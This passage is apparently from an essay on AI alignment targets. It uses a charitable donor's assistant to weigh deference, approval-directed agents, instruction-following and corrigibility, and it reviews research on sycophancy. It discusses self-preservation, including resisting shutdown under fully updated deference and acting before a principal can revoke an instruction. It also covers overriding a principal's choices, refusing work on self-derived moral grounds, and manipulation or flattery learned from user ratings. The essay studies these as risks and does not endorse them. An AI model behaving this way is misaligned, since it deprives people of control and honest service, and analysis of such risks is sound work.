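Now suppose that asking the donor costs 5, for his time and annoyance, and that he answers wrongly 20% of the time. Redirecting still gains 1,000 if it is right and loses 1,000 if it is wrong. If it is right with probability 0.9, then asking him and obeying his answer is worth

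0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 − 5 = 695.

The first term covers the cases where he correctly agrees, and the second covers those where he wrongly agrees. If he refuses, the gift stays where it is and the value is 0.

| Probability that redirecting is right | Redirect without asking | Ask and obey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 800 | 695 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 395 |
| 0.45 | −100 | 245 |

With these figures, overriding him is better only if the probability is above 0.795. More generally, the assistant should override him only if its own chance of being wrong is less than his chance of answering wrongly plus half a percentage point.

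Suppose the assistant puts the probability at 0.9 when it is really 0.6. It overrides him and gains him 200 on average, when asking would have gained him 395. Four times in ten, he loses 1,000. If the true probability is 0.45, he would be better off with no assistant at all. The assistant has no way to notice its overconfidence, because it expects to gain 800 each time and nobody can observe what he would have thought after ten years. It can also err by underestimating how reliably he answers. If he answers wrongly only 5% of the time, asking gains him 845 on average even when the probability really is 0.9, which is more than the 800 from overriding him.

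These figures for asking are based on an assistant that obeys his answer. An assistant that treated his answer only as evidence might override it. If it starts out 90% confident and he refuses, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 69%, so it still expects to do better by redirecting the money. If it starts at 60%, his refusal lowers its confidence to 27%, and it leaves the gift alone. His refusal therefore stops a confident assistant only if the designers have made it binding.

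*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive a series of orders. One always obeys, while the other uses the orders to infer what the human wants and acts on its estimate. If the second robot's model of the human is accurate and it makes the best use of the evidence, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In the long run, it follows an order only when that order is the best one available, so there is a trade-off between obedience and value.

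The result changes if the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated a human whose preferences depended on ten features of each action. When they left some of these features out of the robot's model, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. They call this loss "rebellion regret". When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot became more obedient and still eventually gained the full benefit of acting on its own estimate.

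If the assistant's model of the donor includes how many people a charity helps and how much it helps each of them, but not loyalty, the assistant will treat his gifts to the theatre as mistakes. More evidence won't correct this, because the model can't represent a man who gives out of loyalty.

Milli and colleagues propose a way to catch such gaps. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether a model fitted to each order alone would recommend that order. It nearly always should, so if it often doesn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this check improved the robot's performance when features were missing. It would help an assistant that had overlooked the donor's loyalty, but it wouldn't reveal a consideration that he would discover only after years of reflection, since his present orders don't depend on it. Milli and colleagues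 conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### When the learner has nothing left to ask

An assistant that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Suppose its estimate starts at 60% and it asks the donor, who agrees to the change. The estimate rises to 86%, above the threshold of 79.5%, so next December the assistant redirects the money without asking. If he had refused, the estimate would have fallen to 27%, and the assistant would have asked him again the following year.

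Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes the general difficulty. Suppose people try to shut down a system that is unsure which of several goals is correct. They could argue that they know something about the correct goal that it doesn't, and would pursue that goal better without it. This gives the system a reason to accept shutdown, as long as the possible goals are different enough that it can't do well by guessing or compromising. But the system would do better to stay on, learn what people know by observing them, and then pursue the goal itself. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

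Convincing the system that it can never learn the correct goal from people's behaviour would not make it defer to them, because it would have no reason to expect them to pursue the goal better than it would. It would average over the goals it couldn't rule out and act on that average.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records a short debate between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and worked on the off-switch game. Russell argued that a system would become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero at the start. He added that if the system ended up with a very slightly wrong goal, people would probably still be much better off than if they had pursued their goals unaided. Yudkowsky answered that the system doesn't have to become certain. It stops learning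 when more evidence isn't worth the resources needed to get it, and he expects any learning rule that people can now write down to end up far from human values. The essay concludes that they disagree about whether a system could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

Russell's condition is easier to violate than it sounds. A model with no feature for loyalty assigns zero probability to the donor being loyal, and its designers may never have considered including one. The donor could still stop this assistant by calling his bank, but the problem is serious for systems that can prevent people from correcting them. Even if Russell is right and the system learns the correct goal, it will then stop deferring, so his reply doesn't answer the objection that the donor has a right to decide.

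### If he would want to be asked

Proponents can reply that an accurate learner would respect this right, because the donor's idealized self would want to be consulted. Many people care about running their own lives, and would probably still care after long reflection. In the example with a probability of 0.9, overriding him is worth 105 more than asking. If his objection to being overridden outweighs that difference, the assistant should ask.

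However, this protection weakens as the stakes rise. If redirecting gains or loses 100,000 instead of 1,000, overriding is worth 10,005 more than asking, and his wish to be consulted has to outweigh that. The protection also depends on the assistant's estimate of how much he minds, which could be wrong.

Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, found two kinds of argument in John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty. One is about consequences and can establish only a presumption against interfering with people, while the other is based on the value of free choice itself. Treating consultation as one more thing the donor values gives him only that presumption. To protect him more firmly, the designers would have to require the assistant to get his consent, whatever it estimates about his values. He might well endorse this rule on reflection, but the assistant wouldn't need to predict that to follow it.

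### Using the prediction without acting on it

The assistant could use its estimate of the donor's idealized values only to advise him. It could tell him that he would probably prefer nets after more thought, say how confident it is, and give its reasons. This avoids most of the objection, since he can argue with the reasons and keeps the final say.

Good advice may even make asking better than overriding. When the probability is 0.9, this happens once the donor's error rate falls below 9.5%. If an evening of clear explanation reduced it from 20% to 8%, asking would be worth 815 instead of 695, not counting his time. But if he learned to agree with everything the assistant proposed, asking would be worth 795, the value of overriding him minus the cost of the question. His consent would then be a formality, so it matters whether the advice helps him judge for himself.

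A veto gives the assistant slightly more power. It could refuse to send a payment that it predicts the donor would regret, but could never send the money anywhere else. This seems reasonable because the donor can make a delayed gift later but may be unable to recover a bad one. However, an assistant with an unlimited veto could reject every charity except the one it favoured. A more modest rule would let it hold a payment for three days and require it to explain why, after which the donor could insist on sending the money.

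### People who are manipulated or mistaken

An assistant that always obeys can also harm the person it serves. If a fraudster persuades the donor that the theatre has a new bank account, such an assistant will send the fraudster the $1,000. Few people would object if an assistant held the payment and told the donor about the fraud, even if the donor had sounded very sure when he gave the order.

*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines soft paternalism as the view that interference can be justified only if the person's choice wasn't substantially voluntary. Soft paternalism allows the assistant to override the donor because he never chose to pay a fraudster. Hard paternalism would also allow the assistant to override him when he knows what he is doing.

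Some people can't be asked what they want. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a physician treating an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about which medical risks they would take, but the answers were inconsistent. The physician would estimate the biases behind the answers, remove them, and choose the treatment that the corrected preferences favour. This correction assumes that expected utility theory is the right normative standard. But the physician has to choose something, and a careful guess at what the patient would want is better than ignoring the answers. The donor's assistant can ask him what he wants, so it doesn't have this justification.

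Cases are difficult when the donor can answer but something may be distorting his judgment. Hausman's examples of decision-making flaws include overconfidence, inattention, inertia, conformity and status quo bias. If any one of these made a choice involuntary, soft paternalism would permit almost any intervention. For example, the assistant could cite inertia and status quo bias and redirect the donor's yearly gift.

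A narrower rule would let the assistant interfere only when it can name a specific fact that the donor has got wrong, and only until he has heard the correction. That covers the fraudster's bank account and the theatre's bankruptcy, but not his failure to give the nets more thought. It would also leave some victims of manipulation unprotected, because a manipulator can exploit a lonely man's affections without telling him anything false. To protect them, the assistant would need to judge which influences on a person are illegitimate, and it could then decide that the friend who first took the donor to the theatre was an illegitimate influence too.

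## Whether people's approval is enough

The donor's assistant may not need to work out what he would want after ten years of thought. It could instead aim for his approval of each thing it does. If that were enough, the last premise in the case for a reflective value learner, that nothing simpler would do, would be false.

### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano explains approval-directed agents on Arbital with a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. If r(a) is the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give action a after considering it at length, Arthur chooses the action that maximises

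E[r(a)],

the average over everything Hugh might say, since Arthur can't be sure of his answer.

A chess program with the goal of winning plays the move most likely to win, whether or not anyone understands it, while an AI guided by approval plays the move its overseer would think was good. The AI acts only when an action looks good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits the quality of its decisions. Suppose such an assistant can see that an unusual tax arrangement would double the value of a donor's gift. If the donor would still distrust the arrangement after an evening with the paperwork, the assistant won't use it.

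Hugh can still gain a great deal because Arthur predicts his ratings, so Hugh doesn't have to give them. He can oversee many agents at once, and Arthur can predict what Hugh would conclude after hours of thought, even when a decision doesn't justify a minute of Hugh's time. Arthur can also apply the rule to very small steps. In chess, for instance, Hugh might rate the choice of which line of play to examine next rather than the final move. Christiano thinks that a system making billions of such choices, each based on a prediction of Hugh's careful judgment, could be much smarter than Hugh.

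A careless way of rating can make Arthur reckless. Christiano's example is a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, when it believes that Hugh knows whether it will. The donor's assistant faces a similar choice if the theatre sends new bank details and there is a 1% chance that they come from a fraudster. Given a few hours, the donor would ring the theatre and find out. Suppose he would rate whichever action turned out best at 1 and the other at 0. Paying now then has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting a day has 0.01, so the assistant pays. But a day's delay hardly matters, so he should rate waiting at, say, 0.995 even if the details were genuine. Waiting then has an expected rating of

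0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.995,

and the assistant waits. Christiano would also have Hugh give a low rating to any risk that Arthur took without knowing it was safe.

The overseer, Hugh, and the agent, Arthur, can improve together. An early version of Arthur might advise Hugh while he rates actions, help him design a better way of overseeing, or oversee a more capable successor. Christiano expects this process to produce the very wise overseer that other proposals try to define at the outset. It depends on the early overseers approving of the changes and being able to recognise real improvements. An actual person can take part at every stage, providing a check that a series of purely predicted approvals would otherwise lack after the first step.

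### A few hours at a desk

The rule uses the rating the donor would give after a few hours' thought, so it is a modest idealization procedure. Carlsmith's question about which procedure to use still applies, because the donor might give a different rating after spending those hours reading the theatre's brochure than after spending them talking to a nurse back from Malawi. But the possible ratings probably vary much less than they would after ten years of thought.

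Christiano deliberately limits the conditions for reflection to a narrow range. After very long thought, a person might care less about the real world or decide that he is living in a simulation, so Christiano suggests "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". The results of such short reflection are also easier to predict, and an engineer can check the predictions by having some people think at a desk for an afternoon.

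Relying on approval gives up some of the expected benefits of idealization. If the donor would need years to realize he had been wrong about hens, an approval-directed assistant will not act on that insight until he reaches it himself or approves of a wiser overseer who already has it.

### Failing gently

Christiano also expects the mistakes of approval-directed agents to be less dangerous. If Hugh is apathetic and would barely glance at the actions he rates, Arthur will do sloppy work, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error, because Hugh would correct it. If Arthur turns out cleverer than anyone expected, the main drawback is that some of its cleverness goes unused.

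The designers also don't have to settle everything in advance. An agent with a fixed goal may never correct a mistake in that goal, but Arthur can change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, if Hugh would approve. Christiano recommends that Hugh sometimes rate actions so that Arthur has to consult the real Hugh even when it knows the answer, because Arthur will then also ask when it only thinks it knows. This gives the donor some of the protection of a consent rule, but only if he rates actions that way.

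In a later article on Arbital, Christiano groups approval-directed agents with narrow value learners and systems that do what the user would tell them to do. He calls them all act-based agents because they depend on a person's short-term preferences about actions. He compares the right interpretation of those preferences to the centre of a huge crater. A system that lands anywhere in the crater will, for example, consult the user and avoid manipulating him, which will eventually bring it to the centre. Even a very poor model of people should predict that the user doesn't want to be killed.

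Yudkowsky objected that a system might learn an abstract rule about people, such as that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility. If its idea of utility differed slightly from theirs, it could conclude that they would approve of something that killed them. Christiano was not persuaded, because he thought this was obviously a terrible prediction, though he allowed that it might be obvious only to humans, who have an advantage in predicting other humans.

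Ryan Carey, commenting on the same article, raised a problem that I find harder to dismiss.

 

Actions close to what people normally do are probably safe, but an agent that searches for the highest-rated action may find one far from anything people do, where its estimates are unreliable. Suppose every action deserves a rating of 0.5, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of ten actions will seem to deserve about 0.65 on average, and the best of a million about 0.99. If all the actions are mediocre, the result is only disappointing, but it is dangerous if the agent badly overrates a few harmful actions. In a comment, Carey suggests choosing from the range of things people actually do, which would make the agent safer but less inventive.

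### How far narrow learning goes

Christiano accepts that narrow value learning looks inadequate in the long run, because people will want AI systems to make plans that no human would think of. His defence on Arbital begins with goals that are useful whatever a person ultimately values. People want to keep control of their AI systems, acquire resources, and understand the world and their own wishes. A system could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals without knowing what the resources are for. The donor's assistant could protect his savings, look for fraud and collect good evidence about charities, so that he could better support either the theatre or the nets.

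To do this, the system needs a sound idea of what it means for a person to stay in control. It doesn't need to settle questions on which his intuitions conflict, and it can keep asking him as circumstances change. But control is a difficult concept. If the donor signs whatever his assistant puts in front of him, he formally controls the money, but somebody still has to judge whether that is enough.

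Narrow learning could also improve deliberation. When the donor compares four charities, he may forget the first one's figures before he reaches the last. Forgetting them hinders the comparison he is trying to make that evening, so the assistant can correct the mistake without any view about which charity he should choose. Christiano thinks this kind of correction could be combined with more time or a large group of advisers.

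Christiano's remaining argument is that people with good assistants may be able to make very sophisticated plans themselves, so the assistants would only need to help with each short-term goal. This requires people to keep up with their assistants, because act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. He thinks it would be fine for a person to take a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI system made in seconds, or to delegate the evaluation to others they trust. This arrangement would have to last, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it was when he wrote.

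### When the rating comes straight away

Considered ratings cost far more to collect than instant ones, and companies have trained models on instant ones. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

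The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

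The same kind of evidence then misled OpenAI about whether to release the model. The company had let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and good results on its other tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

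In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to win good ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

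Average ratings would barely reveal this. If manipulation raised the approval rate among the vulnerable 2% of users from 50% to 100%, the overall rate would rise by one percentage point, which a company would probably take for a small improvement. The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results show that training can produce manipulation but don't measure how often it happens in real products.

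### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied real people's reactions. They first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. On 3,027 general questions, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had blamed the writer in every post they chose, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. These figures come from a preprint of the research, which *Science* has since published, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

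Two experiments then measured the effect on users. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read an AI response that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people had an eight-round conversation with one of two versions of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

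| Compared with the critical AI, the supportive AI changed | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were (1 to 7) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (1 to 7) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

People preferred the version of the AI that left them surer of themselves and less willing to reconcile. They also trusted it more, and some described it as objective. But the experiment compared an AI that always took the user's side with one that always took the other person's, so it doesn't show how people would rate a balanced adviser. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was right. Some users may have deserved the support, and some users of the critical version may have felt guilty without good reason.

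### Conversations that users later regretted

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgments are not authentically his own, or his actions don't fit his values. Since a conversation rarely reveals someone's true values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when a user let Claude decide whether his partner was a bad person.

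Claude models screened and classified the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of their classifications fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might severely distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

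Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this was true for each kind of potential.

The pattern was different when conversations showed signs of actual harm. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had acted against their values in this way were rated much lower than average. But when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, ratings were still above average, and most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret.

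So ratings can reveal a mistake the user has noticed, but they may reward one he never notices. The data are limited evidence for this, because people choose which conversations to rate and rate each one as a whole, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also point out that some people may really want to defer to an AI assistant, in which case a high rating isn't necessarily a mistake.

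Sharma and colleagues also tested one way approval enters training. Developers reward language models using a preference model, which predicts which responses people will prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select among them. The selected responses were disempowering about as often as the responses in general. The model didn't favour disempowering answers as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but it did little to reduce their share. The grader that classified the responses was noisy, which makes small effects hard to detect.

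### From a thumbs-up to an evening's thought

These findings are strong evidence against using quick ratings as the target, but much weaker evidence against Christiano's rule, which relies on what a person would say after a few hours, once he understood the situation. A user who regrets a message as soon as he has sent it can see the problem without ten years of reflection. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong before the release, and the company agreed within days of it.

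False beliefs are a harder case, because thinking for longer may only make someone more convinced of them. A man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him could spend that time collecting evidence for it. He needs accurate information, which Christiano's rule includes by asking what an overseer who understands the situation would approve of. But an assistant trained on real answers from misinformed people would learn to predict misinformed approval, so its engineer would have to make sure that the people giving considered ratings knew the facts.

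A defender of distant idealization can ask why reflection should stop after a few hours. If an evening corrects some of the errors in an instant rating, a month would presumably correct more. That is a fair reason to try longer periods, but these studies give no evidence that longer reflection would keep improving people's judgments. They didn't directly test even a few hours. Researchers could do that by asking people to rate an answer immediately, hear the other side of the conflict, and rate the same answer again the next day. Cheng and colleagues think people's preferences may change once they can see that an AI system is flattering them, but leave this to future research.

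Sharma and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of going much further. They hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI system that substitutes its own judgment can disempower someone even if the aim is to help. On this view, an assistant that told the donor what his idealized values were and acted on them could do the same kind of harm as one that told him his wife was toxic. They suggest more modest remedies, such as checking in with users from time to time and training on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction.

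### Shaping the approval it seeks

A capable assistant might make the donor easier to please instead of serving him better. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on whose approval it predicts and when.

Suppose an AI system can send a theatre donor either a flattering message about his generosity or a plain report that the theatre spent his gift on the lobby. Flattery puts him in a good mood, which raises every rating he gives by 0.2. In any given mood, he would rate the plain report 0.1 higher after some thought.

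| | His rating of the flattering message | His rating of the plain report |
|---|---|---|
| After receiving the flattery | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| After receiving the plain report | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A system trained on the ratings it actually receives learns to flatter the man, because flattery gets 0.7 and the report gets 0.6. Arthur instead compares how the man would rate the two actions in the same mood. The report gets the higher rating in both rows, so Arthur has no reason to improve the man's mood first.

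This protection can fail if an action changes how the donor rates that action. Suppose the assistant could persuade him that persuading him was a wonderful idea. He would rate this at 0.1 beforehand and at 1 afterwards. If the assistant predicts his later ratings and expects to persuade him, persuasion will look best, so it will do as it expected. Christiano's version for systems that learn from examples is vulnerable to this because it predicts what the person will say later, which depends on what the assistant expects itself to do. Christiano wouldn't use that version where the stakes were high. A safer rule uses the donor's judgment before the assistant acts, when he would be appalled by a plan to brainwash him, even if he would be pleased once it had worked.

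People sometimes choose in a similar way. A woman who admired her grandfather's honesty may refuse to cheat at cards because she imagines what he would think of it. Planning to deceive him about the cheating wouldn't make her feel better, since the grandfather she imagines would disapprove of that too. This suggests that an intelligent mind can care about approval without trying to get it by trickery, but it doesn't show how to build such a mind. Christiano later worked on a method called iterated distillation and amplification, which repeatedly trains a new system to imitate a person assisted by earlier systems. Someone who doubts that this method would ever produce a very capable system can still think the rule itself is worth keeping.

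The comparison also shows two weaknesses in the rule. The woman relies on her mental picture of her grandfather, who is no longer there to correct it if it is wrong. Arthur likewise needs a learned model of Hugh, because no real person could inspect the millions of plans it considers. Her grandfather's imagined opinion may also be no help if she works in a field he never heard of. An assistant considering a scientific idea unfamiliar to the donor would have the same trouble with the donor's opinion. This is a more serious form of the limit set by the weaker of the two.

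The agent may also do ordinary goal-seeking internally. To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur might search for actions that score highly, and the search could find actions that Hugh overrates because he doesn't understand them. Christiano proposes making the internal steps approval-directed too, so that Arthur wouldn't look for such actions unless Hugh approved of looking. For Christiano, the most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without goals appearing inside it.

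An assistant that talks with the donor every week will influence him even if it isn't trying to. Each December it can ask what he would approve of as he is that day, but by then its earlier advice will have partly shaped him. His answers correct mistakes in its model of him, but they can't show whether he would have approved of the way he has changed, unless somebody asked him before the conversations began.

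## Whether following instructions is enough for now

An approval-directed agent may do things nobody asked for if it expects its overseer to approve. A more modest assistant would do what the donor means by his instructions, and check with him when it is unsure. Researchers call this target instruction-following, and call the person or body who gives the instructions the principal.

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd (2024) prefers instruction-following to human values as the target for the first AGI (artificial general intelligence). By AGI he means a system that pursues goals, understands its own situation and directs its own learning. If he is right, developers don't yet need a system that learns what people would want on reflection, though they may need one later.

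### The boss's holiday

Herd explains the target by describing an ideal employee. When her boss first asks her for some reports, she confirms which reports she will prepare, where she will get the figures and when she will finish. If he tells her to sell more of one product, she doesn't do it by taking customers from another. Even if she is quite certain that deep down he wants a holiday, she won't arrange a month's cover for him without asking, because he would probably dislike having that decision made for him.

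A reflective learner might book the holiday, but the employee wouldn't, even if she were exactly right about what her boss really wants. Similarly, an instruction-following assistant might be sure that the donor would prefer malaria nets after more thought. It would tell him so if he asked, and otherwise it would pay the theatre as instructed.

An assistant that followed the literal instruction would pay the bankrupt theatre's creditors, but Herd's system would not. It has to learn what people tend to mean by their words, which Herd distinguishes from learning what they want. He would even leave "be helpful" out of the system's main aim, because including it would require the system to decide for itself what counts as help. The principal could still ask for a particular kind of help.

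The instructions that matter include those the principal has already given, would give now and will give later. An employee who aims to follow all of them doesn't spend the whole budget on a European office before her boss has seen the plan. An assistant with the same aim wouldn't sign a donor up to a binding ten-year pledge just because he once said he wanted to be a reliable supporter.

### The case for doing this first

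Herd accepts that people may eventually want AI systems to act on human values, but argues that they should start with something easier.

1. It is easier for a system to learn what instructions mean than to learn what people value.
2. The instructions it follows include the instruction to stop.
3. Capability grows gradually, so people can find and correct mistakes before the system is powerful enough to make them disastrous.
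4. Systems built this way can later help people work out what they value and how to build systems that act on it.

Herd concludes that developers should aim at instruction-following now and leave idealized values for later. He compares instruction-following only with trying to give the first AGI human values, and he thinks it would probably be wiser to stop developing AGI.

The first premise has a good deal in its favour. If the assistant misreads an instruction, the donor can tell it the same evening that he meant something else. His answer provides ground truth, which nobody has for the views he would hold after ten years of thought. The assistant still needs some judgment, for instance to suspect a mistake when he types an extra zero and asks for a gift of $10,000. But it can ask him what he meant without a theory of his biases, and he can answer in a sentence.

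Herd estimated in 2024 that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. That isn't enough by itself, so much of the case for following instructions depends on the system checking with its principal. If a system understands each instruction with an independent probability of 0.9, it has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of understanding twenty in a row. If checking catches nine out of ten misunderstandings, the chance rises to about 82% (0.99^20).

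The third and fourth premises describe how people would use the system while it improved. They would tell it to be honest, ask how it would interpret various commands, inspect its internal workings and have it predict the consequences of anything important before doing it. They would repeat this as it became more capable, and retrain it whenever they disliked the answers. Herd expects the change from roughly human ability to far greater ability to take months or years. If it took days, he thinks the plan might be too risky.

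### Yudkowsky's second AI

This position is compatible with supporting coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), since Yudkowsky also wants to start with something else. Arbital suggests CEV as a target that everyone on a project might accept for their second AI. The first should probably be a "Task AGI", which carries out limited jobs that people give it. It would do something relatively simple that got everyone out of immediate danger, and CEV would be the answer to what to do next.

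Arbital's reasons for the delay resemble Herd's. A system pursuing CEV would be harder to keep safe than one with a limited task, because its mission would be open-ended and it would act on its own. The goal is also recursive, since the system could replace the procedure that defines the goal. Even phrases such as "know more" seem complicated and full of value judgments. Engineers might first have to build a system that understands what people mean, and then tell it to carry out CEV. The ability to follow instructions would then be part of CEV as well as an alternative to it.

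Herd and Yudkowsky agree that the first system should not pursue idealized values, but they largely disagree about what it should be like. Herd imagines a general agent that people direct for years as it improves, while Yudkowsky imagines a system that does much less. The objection that a reflective learner is "not needed yet" therefore applies only to people who want to build one now.

There may still be a reason to work on CEV early. People can agree on a method more easily before they know its result, and before anyone controls the system and has something to lose. Arbital therefore suggests setting up commitments now to keep whoever builds the later system working on CEV.

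### Telling it to stop

Herd himself described a problem with the second premise a year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), although the premise sounds almost true by definition because "stop" is an instruction. Developers currently train models to carry out the last instruction they received. A system whose top priority is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches it off or gives it another goal, so a capable enough system has a reason to prevent both.

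Suppose the donor tells his assistant to get the gift to the theatre by 31 December, and on the 30th he starts to have doubts. If the assistant's main goal is to carry out that instruction, its best option is to send the money before he can change his mind.

Herd's first remedy is to make the system prioritize following the next instruction over completing the current one. But then it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't follow further instructions once it was off. He therefore proposes that the system's first priority be to shut down if the principal says so, its second to remain open to new instructions, and its third to carry out the latest one. He would also add instructions against coercing the principal. Herd admits that this feels like a "clumsy hack", though he notes that current models are fairly good at ranking several goals.

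Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) gives a different reason for a system to stop. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it, and Christiano uses the word broadly, to include keeping them informed and in control. An agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences needs no ranked list, since in his view it turns off because the overseer wants it off, and even a poor model of the overseer should predict that.

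He contrasts this with a system that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals and expects correction to serve them. A slight difference in goals could make the system and its overseer adversaries. The robot in the off-switch game has a similar weakness, since it defers only while it expects to learn something from the human.

Christiano also expects corrigible systems to correct their errors when they design their successors. A system with a distorted copy of the donor's values will normally pass the distortion on. But if it is trying to build a successor that serves the donor's actual preferences, it can predict that he would want a more accurate copy, even before it can work out how to improve it.

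Yudkowsky doubts that good behaviour in a weak system is enough evidence that it will stay corrigible. He thinks a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the principle behind that behaviour with greater intelligence. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a rule it could reconsider. He concedes that if a system has to learn this way of reasoning, the learning could fail in unfamiliar situations. The system's ability to correct itself is therefore no protection against a failure large enough to disable that ability.

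### One aim or several

Max Harms goes further than Christiano by proposing corrigibility as a system's *only* top-level goal. Such an agent would treat itself as a possibly flawed tool and focus on keeping its principal able to fix it. It would have no moral aims of its own to defend. If the principal asked for something terrible, the agent would check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences and then do it, so how it behaves depends heavily on who the principal is.

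Herd thinks Harms's target is probably better than his own. A system with this single goal wouldn't resist shutdown to finish a task. It would also avoid another problem Herd identified in 2025, which comes from training a system to do several things at once. Developers now train language models to predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. A system that remembers its conclusions can think about how these aims fit together, and Herd expects the results to be hard to predict.

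Suppose developers train the donor's assistant both to obey him and to refuse to cause harm. After a year of managing his money, it might conclude that paying for a new lobby while children die of malaria counts as causing harm, and refuse to pay. It would have reached its own moral position by interpreting a safety rule, even though nobody had told it to learn his idealized values or anyone else's.

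However, Herd doubts that developers will adopt Harms's proposal, because it would require them to give up their current training methods. He regards instruction-following as a less reliable substitute for corrigibility, but one that developers are much more likely to use.

### The valet and the photograph albums

Stuart Armstrong argues in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that following instructions isn't as separate from learning what people would want on reflection as it looks. His example is an ageing billionaire who wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet to bring the family photograph albums. The billionaire doesn't have time to look through them all, so the valet could change the will by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top. That would be manipulation, and an honest valet would bring a representative selection or ask what his employer wanted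 to judge by.

Armstrong then makes the valet's job harder. The billionaire says that he cares only whether the young men are kind, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. Alternatively, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he misremembers what he was like then. The valet would have to choose whether to serve him as he is now, as he was in his prime, or as he thinks he was.

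In the last version, the billionaire has decided to give to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes one good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could emphasise administrative costs, health, animals or people close to home, or could appeal to his employer's feelings. Any of these would fit the billionaire's half-formed values, but each could lead him to different values. The donor's assistant is in the same position if the donor tells it to help him give better.

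Armstrong thinks a system could learn to avoid obvious abuses such as threats, tricks and slanted information. But avoiding these wouldn't help if the system could persuade anybody of anything in one gentle and enjoyable hour. He concludes that we would have to judge its influence by the outcome, comparing what the person came to believe and value with what they ought to have. To do this, the system needs to know most of what a value learner needs to know. Armstrong asks why a system with that knowledge shouldn't pursue those values directly.

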